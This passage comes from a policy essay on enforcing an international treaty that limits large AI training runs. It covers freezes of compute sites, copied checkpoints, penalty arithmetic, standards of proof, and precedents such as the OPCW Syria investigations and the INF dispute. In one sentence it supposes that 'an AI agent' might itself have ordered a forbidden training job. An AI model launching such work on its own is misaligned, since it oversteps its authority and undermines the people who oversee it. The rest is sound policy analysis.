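If detection takes two weeks and the freeze takes a day, the treaty body would stop the example site on day 15 of its 58-day run, after about 5.2×10^24 operations. The investigation could then take months without giving the violator more time at that site. The rules on interim measures have to settle whether the suspicion justifies freezing a site whose operator may be innocent. If the run used 100,000 chips, the treaty body would have to detect it within 4.8 days. A run of 10^24 operations on that many chips would take seven hours, which is too short for any procedure that requires people to meet. Only an automatic block, such as a chip that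 stops working without a valid licence, could stop it.

A freeze stops the chips, but the violator may already have copied the unfinished model. Training software regularly saves such copies, called checkpoints. Suppose the treaty body freezes the example site when the run is 80 per cent complete, and the operator has already sent the latest checkpoint to a secret site with 2,000 chips. Those chips would need 58 days to finish the remaining 4×10^24 operations.

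Such a site could be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can detect most data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner does not try to hide them. Below that size, the cooling equipment starts to look like that of an ordinary commercial building. A 100-chip site fits in a 12-metre shipping container. A freeze therefore works best if the treaty already limits how much data can leave the building, and investigators should ask for every checkpoint when they arrive.

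### Proof that arrives after the run

The verifier can challenge old hashes for years, so it may still prove a violation long after the run, but by then the violator may have finished the model and hidden a copy. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, and a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run. The MIRI draft allows groups of up to 16 H100s to operate without monitoring. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough for a one-terabyte model, so a violator could run the finished model on a cluster that the treaty doesn't require it to declare.

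Barnett points out that even a government that had deleted every copy might be unable to prove it to its rivals. This weakens any order to delete a forbidden model, including the lesser penalty for cases where nobody can establish who ordered the run. It also weakens the LessWrong essay's proposal to destroy existing frontier models. Destroying the known copies would still make such models harder to obtain, but no state could be certain that its rival hadn't kept one.

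A hidden copy is less useful than a legal one. A state couldn't serve millions of customers from 16 chips, and if it used monitored chips, an audit might find that the model wasn't on the approved list. Late proof can therefore deter a company or government that wants to profit from large-scale use. It is a much weaker deterrent against one that needs to use the model only a few times, for instance to design a weapon or discover a more efficient way to train the next model. Barnett concludes that preventing the training of catastrophically dangerous models would be far less costly than trying to contain them afterwards.

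### Penalties that outlast the gain

If the treaty partners can't take the model back, they can still try to make the violation unprofitable. Suppose a forbidden model gives the violator an advantage worth one unit a month for L months, and the others eventually prove the violation with probability q. If the penalty costs the violator one unit a month for K months, cheating doesn't pay on average when

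q × K > L.

If an advantage lasts a year and the chance of proof is 50 per cent, the penalty must last more than two years. Without a treaty, rivals would soon end the advantage by building a similar model, but treaty members have agreed not to, so the advantage could last as long as the restrictions do. The penalty would then have to last even longer, or the other states would have to free themselves from the limits.

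*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the second response. In the model, a leading country and a follower pause AI development, and if one discovers that the other is secretly advancing, it starts developing again. The response window is the time the follower would need to catch up with the leader, minus the delay in responding. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so by month 24 the follower would need only 5.74 months, even though neither country's AI has improved.

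In Gan's example, a shorter window requires more monitoring to deter cheating, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one country. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it would make cooperation impossible from the start. These numbers are illustrative and depend on assumptions such as computing power doubling every six months. A treaty that limited chip production would slow that growth. A 48.5-day procedure seems manageable within a window of several months, but each week it takes leaves the other state one less week to catch up.

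Restricting the supply of new chips would be a longer-lasting penalty. The LessWrong essay notes that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips, about 60 a year at $200 million to $400 million each. But export controls already keep these machines out of China, so China couldn't be penalized by losing access to them. A violator would also keep its existing chips unless it agreed to surrender them.

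No penalty of this kind can deter a government that expects a forbidden model to give it a permanent advantage, or make up for a catastrophe that the model causes. For such models, the parties have to stop the run before it finishes. For less dangerous ones, they can investigate more slowly if they preserve the evidence and keep the penalty in place for longer than the violator benefits.

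## Who declares a violation, and why findings are disputed

Before treaty members can penalise a state, someone has to decide that it broke the rules. This involves three decisions. The first is what happened, such as whether a data centre ran a forbidden training job. The second is who was responsible, since the job may have been the work of a government, a company, a rogue employee, a foreign saboteur or an AI agent. The third is what the consequences should be, including whether to formally declare a breach and what penalty to impose.

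Treaties often give several of these decisions to the same body. MIRI's draft, for example, would let its Executive Council both find a violation and choose the penalty. But the decisions require different people. Engineers can establish that a job ran, and investigators may be able to trace who ordered it, but only governments can impose sanctions.

Merging the decisions can also waste good evidence. Suppose a treaty body is 95 per cent sure that a forbidden job ran, and 80 per cent sure that, if the job ran, the government ordered it. Its confidence that the government broke the treaty is then 0.95 × 0.80, or 76 per cent. If it can announce only "violation" or "no violation", doubts about who gave the order may keep it from reporting that the job ran.

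The same kind of conduct can also have different consequences. In 2004, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium. The IAEA's governing board expressed serious concern but did not declare South Korea in non-compliance. In September 2005, the board declared Iran in non-compliance, by 22 votes to one with 12 abstentions. Iran had hidden far more for far longer, so the difference was defensible, but the board had no agreed rule for when such conduct amounts to non-compliance.

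### Who could decide

| Body | Best suited to | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical secretariat | Facts | Permanent staff who use the same methods in every case | Depends on member states for money and access |
| Panel of experts | Facts and responsibility | Can include experts whom each side trusts | Experts may divide along national lines |
| Vote of member states | Declaring a breach, penalties | Political authority | Alliances may outweigh evidence |
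| UN Security Council | Binding sanctions | Can oblige every state to act | Any of five permanent members can veto |
| Each party for itself | Its own response | Speed, and use of secret intelligence | Other states need not believe it |

The United States and China are both permanent members of the Security Council, so each could veto sanctions against itself. The UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement. The International Court of Justice could rule on a dispute only if both states consented. Neither country accepts the Court's general jurisdiction in advance, so an AI treaty would need a clause giving it jurisdiction.

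Letting each party decide for itself whether another has violated the treaty is less of a problem if the treaty requires little. The agreement that War on the Rocks describes would let both countries keep developing AI but require them to declare large training runs. A state that suspected an undeclared run would have to convince only its own leaders before speeding up its own work. It would have to convince other countries if it wanted them to join in sanctions.

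### How much proof is enough

International investigators often look for "reasonable grounds to believe" that something happened. This standard requires more than suspicion, but it can be met even if an innocent explanation remains possible. Many civil courts and arbitrators ask whether a claim is more likely true than false. For the gravest charges against a state, the International Court of Justice requires evidence that is "fully conclusive".

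The right standard depends on the harm that a mistake would do, as it does when a treaty body considers freezing a site. If F is the harm of condemning an innocent state and M the harm of clearing a guilty one, condemning the state does less harm on average when the probability of guilt is above

F / (F + M).

The threshold is 50 per cent if the two mistakes are equally harmful, and 95 per cent if condemning an innocent state is 19 times as harmful. Judges don't calculate this way, but the formula explains why an order to preserve records needs less proof than sanctions do. In the earlier example of monthly tests, the probability of a violation was 8.3 per cent after one alarm and 89 per cent after two independent ones. One alarm could justify asking questions, while two would meet the civil standard but fall short of 95 per cent.

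The Court applied its strictest standard in its 2007 ruling on Bosnia's accusation of genocide against Serbia. It found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica, but not that Serbia had committed it through them. It held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide. Because the Court decided what had happened separately from who was responsible, it could state the facts firmly even though it rejected the main charge.

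Physical evidence did not meet the Court's standard in a case between Iran and the United States. In April 1988, a mine damaged an American warship in the Persian Gulf, and the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms four days later. Its main evidence that Iran had laid the mine was that other mines in the area had serial numbers matching those of known Iranian mines. In 2003, the Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". A matching serial number on a smuggled AI chip would have the same weakness, because it shows where the chip came from but not who used it.

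In a 2005 judgment on Uganda's military actions in Congo, the International Court of Justice said it treats material with caution if it was prepared specially for a case or comes from a single source. It prefers evidence from the time of the events. This preference favours cryptographic records, because both sides would hold the hashes before any dispute began.

| Evidence | What it could prove about the facts | What it could prove about responsibility |
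|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic record and successful replay | Fully conclusive for the recorded work | Reasonable grounds at most, from login and access records |
| Forensic report on a chip | More likely than not, and sometimes conclusive, that someone altered it | Reasonable grounds, if few people handled the chip |
| Intelligence claim | Reasonable grounds for an inspection | Sometimes the only evidence of an order, but hard to test |

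These ratings are judgements, since no court has ruled on such a case. The rating for cryptographic records rests on how hard it is to prepare two records with the same hash, which a prover would have to do to swap one for the other. With a good 256-bit hash function, this takes about 2^128 (3.4×10^38) attempts. At 10^21 attempts a second, roughly the speed of the Bitcoin network in 2025, that would take about ten billion years. The weak points are the tap that made the hash, the software that classified the work, and anything that never crossed the tap.

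An intelligence claim can be true and still fail as evidence, because the accused state can't examine it. The mistaken American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 made this problem worse, and Russia's ambassador brought them up in the Security Council during the dispute over Syria.

### The joint investigation in Syria

The Syrian civil war produced the most detailed record of disputed findings under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, and an OPCW Fact-Finding Mission began investigating reported chemical attacks the following year. The mission could determine whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. In August 2015, the Security Council created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible. Both Russia and the United States supported it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria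 CW Probe*.

The Mechanism blamed both sides in the war. SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats* lists four attacks that the Mechanism attributed to the Syrian government, three with chlorine and one with the nerve agent sarin. The Mechanism attributed two other attacks, both with mustard agent, to the armed group Islamic State (ISIL).

The sarin attack hit the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. Three days later, the United States fired missiles at the Syrian airbase at Shayrat, from which it believed the attack had come. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism reported more than six months after that. Its *Seventh report* (2017) explains that the Mechanism had no judicial powers and depended on voluntary cooperation. For Khan Shaykhun and one of the mustard attacks together, its staff interviewed more than 30 victims and witnesses and obtained forensic analysis of more than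 250 videos and photographs. They required independent corroboration for every significant element.

The Mechanism's investigators did not visit Khan Shaykhun. Someone had disturbed the crater and later filled it with concrete, and the town was in a war zone under the control of a listed terrorist group. The Mechanism's leaders acknowledged that a visit would have been useful but decided that what it could still reveal did not justify the danger. They found the evidence sufficient to hold Syria responsible, but Syria denied using chemical weapons.

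Russia's UN ambassador, Nebenzia (2017), in *Letter dated 31 October 2017 from the Permanent Representative*, rejected the finding for several reasons:

- Investigators had not visited the town, and when they finally went to the Shayrat airbase they took no samples.
- Unidentified people had removed the bomb fragments from the crater, so nobody could prove where the fragments came from.
- Hospitals had recorded 57 of 247 patients as arriving before the attack, including some at a hospital 125 kilometres away.
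- The sarin's chemical markers matched Syria's production method, but Syria had described that method to the OPCW in 2013, so others could have copied it.

Nebenzia concluded that opponents of the Syrian government had probably staged the attack. Some of his objections were reasonable. The investigators accepted that the break in custody made the fragments weaker evidence, and they could only assume that chaotic record-keeping explained the early admissions. If someone could have copied the sarin, the markers alone did not identify the attacker.

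But these gaps do not show that anyone staged the attack, and some of Nebenzia's criticism was inaccurate. The Mechanism blamed ISIL for a mustard attack because of the direction the shells came from, their range of one to two kilometres, and ISIL's positions around the village, as well as the fact that no other local group was known to have used the agent. Nebenzia claimed that this last point was the only reason. He added that no criminal court would consider such evidence, but the Mechanism was not a criminal court and could not order anyone to testify.

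### Four votes in the Security Council

The Mechanism's mandate was due to expire in mid-November 2017. The Security Council voted on a one-year extension on 24 October, two days before the Khan Shaykhun report was due. Russia wanted to read the report first. Supporters of an immediate vote replied that linking the renewal to the findings would politicise the investigation. They also recalled that a late renewal in 2016 had stopped work for months and caused the Mechanism to lose many experienced staff, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*.

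The Security Council voted three more times in November. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate* covers the first two votes, on an American and a Russian draft. The American draft called for high standards and kept the Mechanism's existing levels of evidence. The Russian draft criticised the lack of site visits and the incomplete chain of custody, and would have sent investigators to both Khan Shaykhun and the airbase. On the last day, Japan proposed a 30-day extension to allow more time for talks, but Russia also vetoed that proposal, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017).

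| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2017 | One-year extension | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russian veto |
| 16 November 2017 | American draft, one-year extension | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russian veto |
| 16 November 2017 | Russian draft, extension with new methods | 4 | 7 | 4 | Too few votes |
| 17 November 2017 | Japanese draft, 30-day extension | 12 | 2 | 1 | Russian veto |

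Only Russia and Bolivia voted against the extensions. The American ambassador, Nikki Haley, accused Russia of wanting reports only if they did not blame Syria. Nebenzia replied that he would accept an extension if the Council corrected the Mechanism's methods. Egypt also questioned the methods. It had voted for the October draft, but abstained on the American draft in November and called for visits to the sites of attacks. China also wanted better methods and abstained on all three vetoed drafts.

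Site visits and an unbroken chain of custody are sensible requirements. But Russia made them a condition of renewal after the Mechanism had blamed its ally, so other governments could treat them as an excuse. If the Council had decided in 2015 what investigators should do when a site was too dangerous to visit, Russia's objections and motives would have been easier to judge.

### The OPCW's power to assign blame

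With the Security Council deadlocked, Britain took the matter to a special conference of the Convention's members. On 27 June 2018, they voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session of the Conference* (2018) lists India and South Africa among the opponents, along with Russia, China, Iran and Syria.

The decision needed two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, and received 77 per cent. SIPRI reports 26 abstentions. If they had counted, the share in favour would have been 62 per cent and the decision would have failed.

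*Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018), delivered by Russia's delegate, argued that the Convention gave no OPCW body the power to assign blame. In Russia's view, members could create that power only by amending the treaty, and attribution was part of the Security Council's exclusive power to take coercive measures. The OPCW's decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), relies on articles that let the conference review compliance and decide any matter within the Convention's scope.

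The supporters' reading is plausible, since naming an attacker is not in itself a coercive measure. Russia's objection also had an obvious tactical use, because a single negative vote can defeat an amendment to the Convention, and Russia or Syria could have blocked one. An AI treaty could avoid this argument by stating from the start who may attribute a violation.

The OPCW then set up an Investigation and Identification Team to identify who was responsible for attacks. According to the OPCW (2023), the team cannot make final findings of non-compliance, which are left to the organisation's political bodies, or decide individual criminal guilt, which is left to courts. In April 2021, after the team had attributed three attacks to the Syrian air force, the members voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW.

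### The dispute over Douma

On 7 April 2018, rescuers reported a chemical attack in Douma, near Damascus, as Syrian government forces were retaking the town. The United States, Britain and France fired missiles at Syrian targets a week later, before the OPCW's inspectors had entered Douma. An interim report in July found no trace of nerve agents (OPCW, 2018). The final report, in March 2019, found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. It also noted signs of tampering at the site, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack*.

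Two months later, an internal assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, appeared online. Henderson thought the two gas cylinders found at the site were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. This mattered because only the government side had aircraft. In a statement to a UN meeting in January 2020, Henderson also claimed that managers had taken the inspectors who had visited Douma off the investigation. He said that by July 2018 the team had serious doubts that a chemical attack had taken place.

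Russia had convened that meeting and set out its case in the record it circulated at the UN. Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Alexander Shulgin, said opposition fighters had carried the cylinders into the buildings to fake an attack. Russia had brought 13 people to The Hague, including a boy from a widely shown hospital video, to deny that the video showed poisoned patients. But they spoke after Syrian and Russian forces had taken control of Douma, so investigators could not assume they were free to describe an attack by the government. Opposition witnesses, for their part, had reasons to blame the government.

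The OPCW replied in its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020). According to the report, Henderson had a minor supporting role and no access to the witness interviews, the laboratory results or the work of three outside experts on the cylinders. He had shared secret files with university professors without permission. A second critic, Brendan Whelan, had never left the command post in Damascus. He had agreed to the interim report in writing and left the OPCW in August 2018, before most of the analysis took place. The investigators did not find enough evidence that either man had put the assessment online.

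This reply gives good reasons to doubt that Henderson and Whelan knew all the evidence, but it does not show that Henderson's engineering was wrong. Showing that would require comparing his calculations with those of the three outside experts, and Shulgin complained that the OPCW refused to publish the experts' full reports. The OPCW cited the experts' safety, although Russia said it wanted their reasoning, not their names. Western governments also blocked a Russian proposal to question all the investigators together, which American diplomats reportedly compared to Stalin's trials. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings* reports that Bellingcat, an investigative website, and other outside reviewers thought the leaked documents did not undermine the final report.

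The attribution team investigated Douma for two more years. In January 2023, almost five years after the missile strikes, it found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders on two apartment buildings, killing 43 people it identified by name (OPCW (2023)). It also investigated other explanations from Syria and its supporters but found no concrete information to support them.

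The dispute over the inspectors lasted even longer. In 2026, an employment tribunal of the International Labour Organization ruled that the OPCW had not followed due process when it censured Whelan, and awarded him €20,000. Whelan (2026) describes the ruling as vindication, though not a complete victory. A post on Al-Bab, a blog critical of Whelan, points out that the case concerned disciplinary procedure and not what happened in Douma (*Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them*, 2026). Even so, the procedural failure gave opponents of the finding a new argument eight years after the attack.

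### A secret missile and a misread earthquake

Governments that rely on secret intelligence may be unable to prove an accusation without exposing how they learned of the violation. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing such a missile, but it did not publicly identify the missile as the 9M729 until late 2017. It had given Russia some details privately but withheld others to protect its sources.

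In November 2018, the American intelligence chief, Dan Coats, gave more detail about the accusation. He said Russia had tested the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then over shorter distances from a mobile one. The treaty allowed the fixed-launcher tests for some other types of missile, but Coats said the two sets of tests together had given Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia said the range was only 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's canister and launcher to foreign officers, but the United States and most of its allies stayed away because a display could not reveal the range. Russia also accused the United States of placing forbidden launchers in Romania.

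The INF Treaty had no neutral body to decide the facts, and its inspections had ended in 2001. NATO endorsed the American finding that Russia had violated the treaty, which ended in August 2019. The United States may well have been right, but governments without access to its intelligence had to take its word for much of the case.

Under an AI treaty, the verifier could reduce this problem by using intelligence only to choose where to look. If a spy reported a forbidden job, the verifier could challenge the committed records from that period and rely on them instead of the spy's report. To protect the source, it could request the suspicious record along with a thousand others. This approach would not work if the job had run at an undeclared site.

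A government can also draw the wrong conclusion from its own secret evidence. On 16 August 1997, seismometers detected a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. American officials had already seen activity at the site and suspected a secret test. The press reported the suspicion later that month, when the US Senate was about to receive the test-ban treaty.

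Seismologists outside the government checked the claim with data from stations in several countries. They placed the tremor under the Kara Sea, roughly 130 kilometres from the test site. A smaller tremor about four hours later looked like an aftershock, which also pointed to an earthquake. In November, after a review by outside experts, the CIA accepted that the event was not a nuclear test. The work at the site and the earthquake were both innocent but had looked suspicious together. Because scientists in different countries could examine the seismic data, they corrected the mistake in less than three months.

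### Making findings harder to dismiss

An AI treaty should specify, before any case arises, what standard of proof each decision requires and what other evidence investigators may use if they can't reach a site. Reasonable grounds might be enough for an inspection, while a finding that a government ordered a violation would need much stronger proof. The parties would also have to test and approve the verification tools in advance. Shih and colleagues, a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, discuss how the two countries could conduct verification research that both would trust. If both sides have helped find and fix a device's flaws, neither can easily dismiss an unwelcome result as foreign manipulation.

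Sealed records held by both sides would prevent some of the arguments that arose in Syria, where nobody could establish when the disputed hospital entries had been written or where the bomb fragments had been. Timed hashes would prevent such doubts about a data centre's records. For physical parts, such as a suspect chip, inspectors could photograph the seal at every transfer and give each side the hash of the photograph.

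Choosing laboratories by lot would make the forensic work harder to corrupt. The OPCW sends samples to at least two laboratories from a list of those that have passed its tests. Suppose an AI treaty had a list of 20 approved laboratories and one state secretly controlled two of them. If that state could choose the three laboratories for a case, it would have a majority. If a public draw chose them, the chance that it would control at least two would be

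18 / 1,140 ≈ 1.6 per cent,

because only 18 of the 1,140 possible groups of three contain both corrupt laboratories. The treaty body could also send each laboratory several unlabelled chips, some of them normal and some deliberately altered, to check that it could tell the difference. Few laboratories can examine the most advanced chips, though, so the list might be much shorter than 20.

Investigators who disagree with a finding should be able to publish a dissent alongside it, as judges on the International Court of Justice routinely do. In the Douma case, Henderson's assessment was leaked, so the public read it without the evidence he had not seen and without a reply. A better rule would give dissenters access to the whole file and require the report to include their arguments, with secrets removed, and the majority's answer.

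Publishing dissents has drawbacks. The accused state will quote them, and a government may pressure its own nationals on the panel to write one. A dissent should therefore have to identify the measurement or inference it disputes, so that outside engineers can judge whether it describes a real error.

### When a powerful state rejects the finding

These rules can make a finding more convincing, but a powerful state can still reject it. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have both rejected major international rulings. In 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016, an arbitration tribunal rejected most of China's claims in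 the South China Sea. China had refused to take part and declared the ruling void.

A well-supported finding can still influence states that have not taken a side. Their help would matter if the penalty depended on them, for example if they had to restrict the supply of chipmaking equipment. But War on the Rocks notes that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

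States can agree to put something at risk before a dispute begins. In 1981, after the hostage crisis, Iran and the United States set up a claims tribunal with three members appointed by each government and three neutral members. They also placed $1 billion of frozen Iranian money in an account to pay successful American claimants, so the tribunal did not need Iran's consent each time it ordered a payment. The two governments remained hostile, but American claimants eventually received more than $2 billion.

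An AI treaty could require similar deposits in a third country. If a violator expected to gain $10 billion and had a 50 per cent chance of losing the case, the deposit would have to exceed $20 billion to make cheating unprofitable. A government that valued a secret model at more than its deposit could still reject the finding and forfeit the money.
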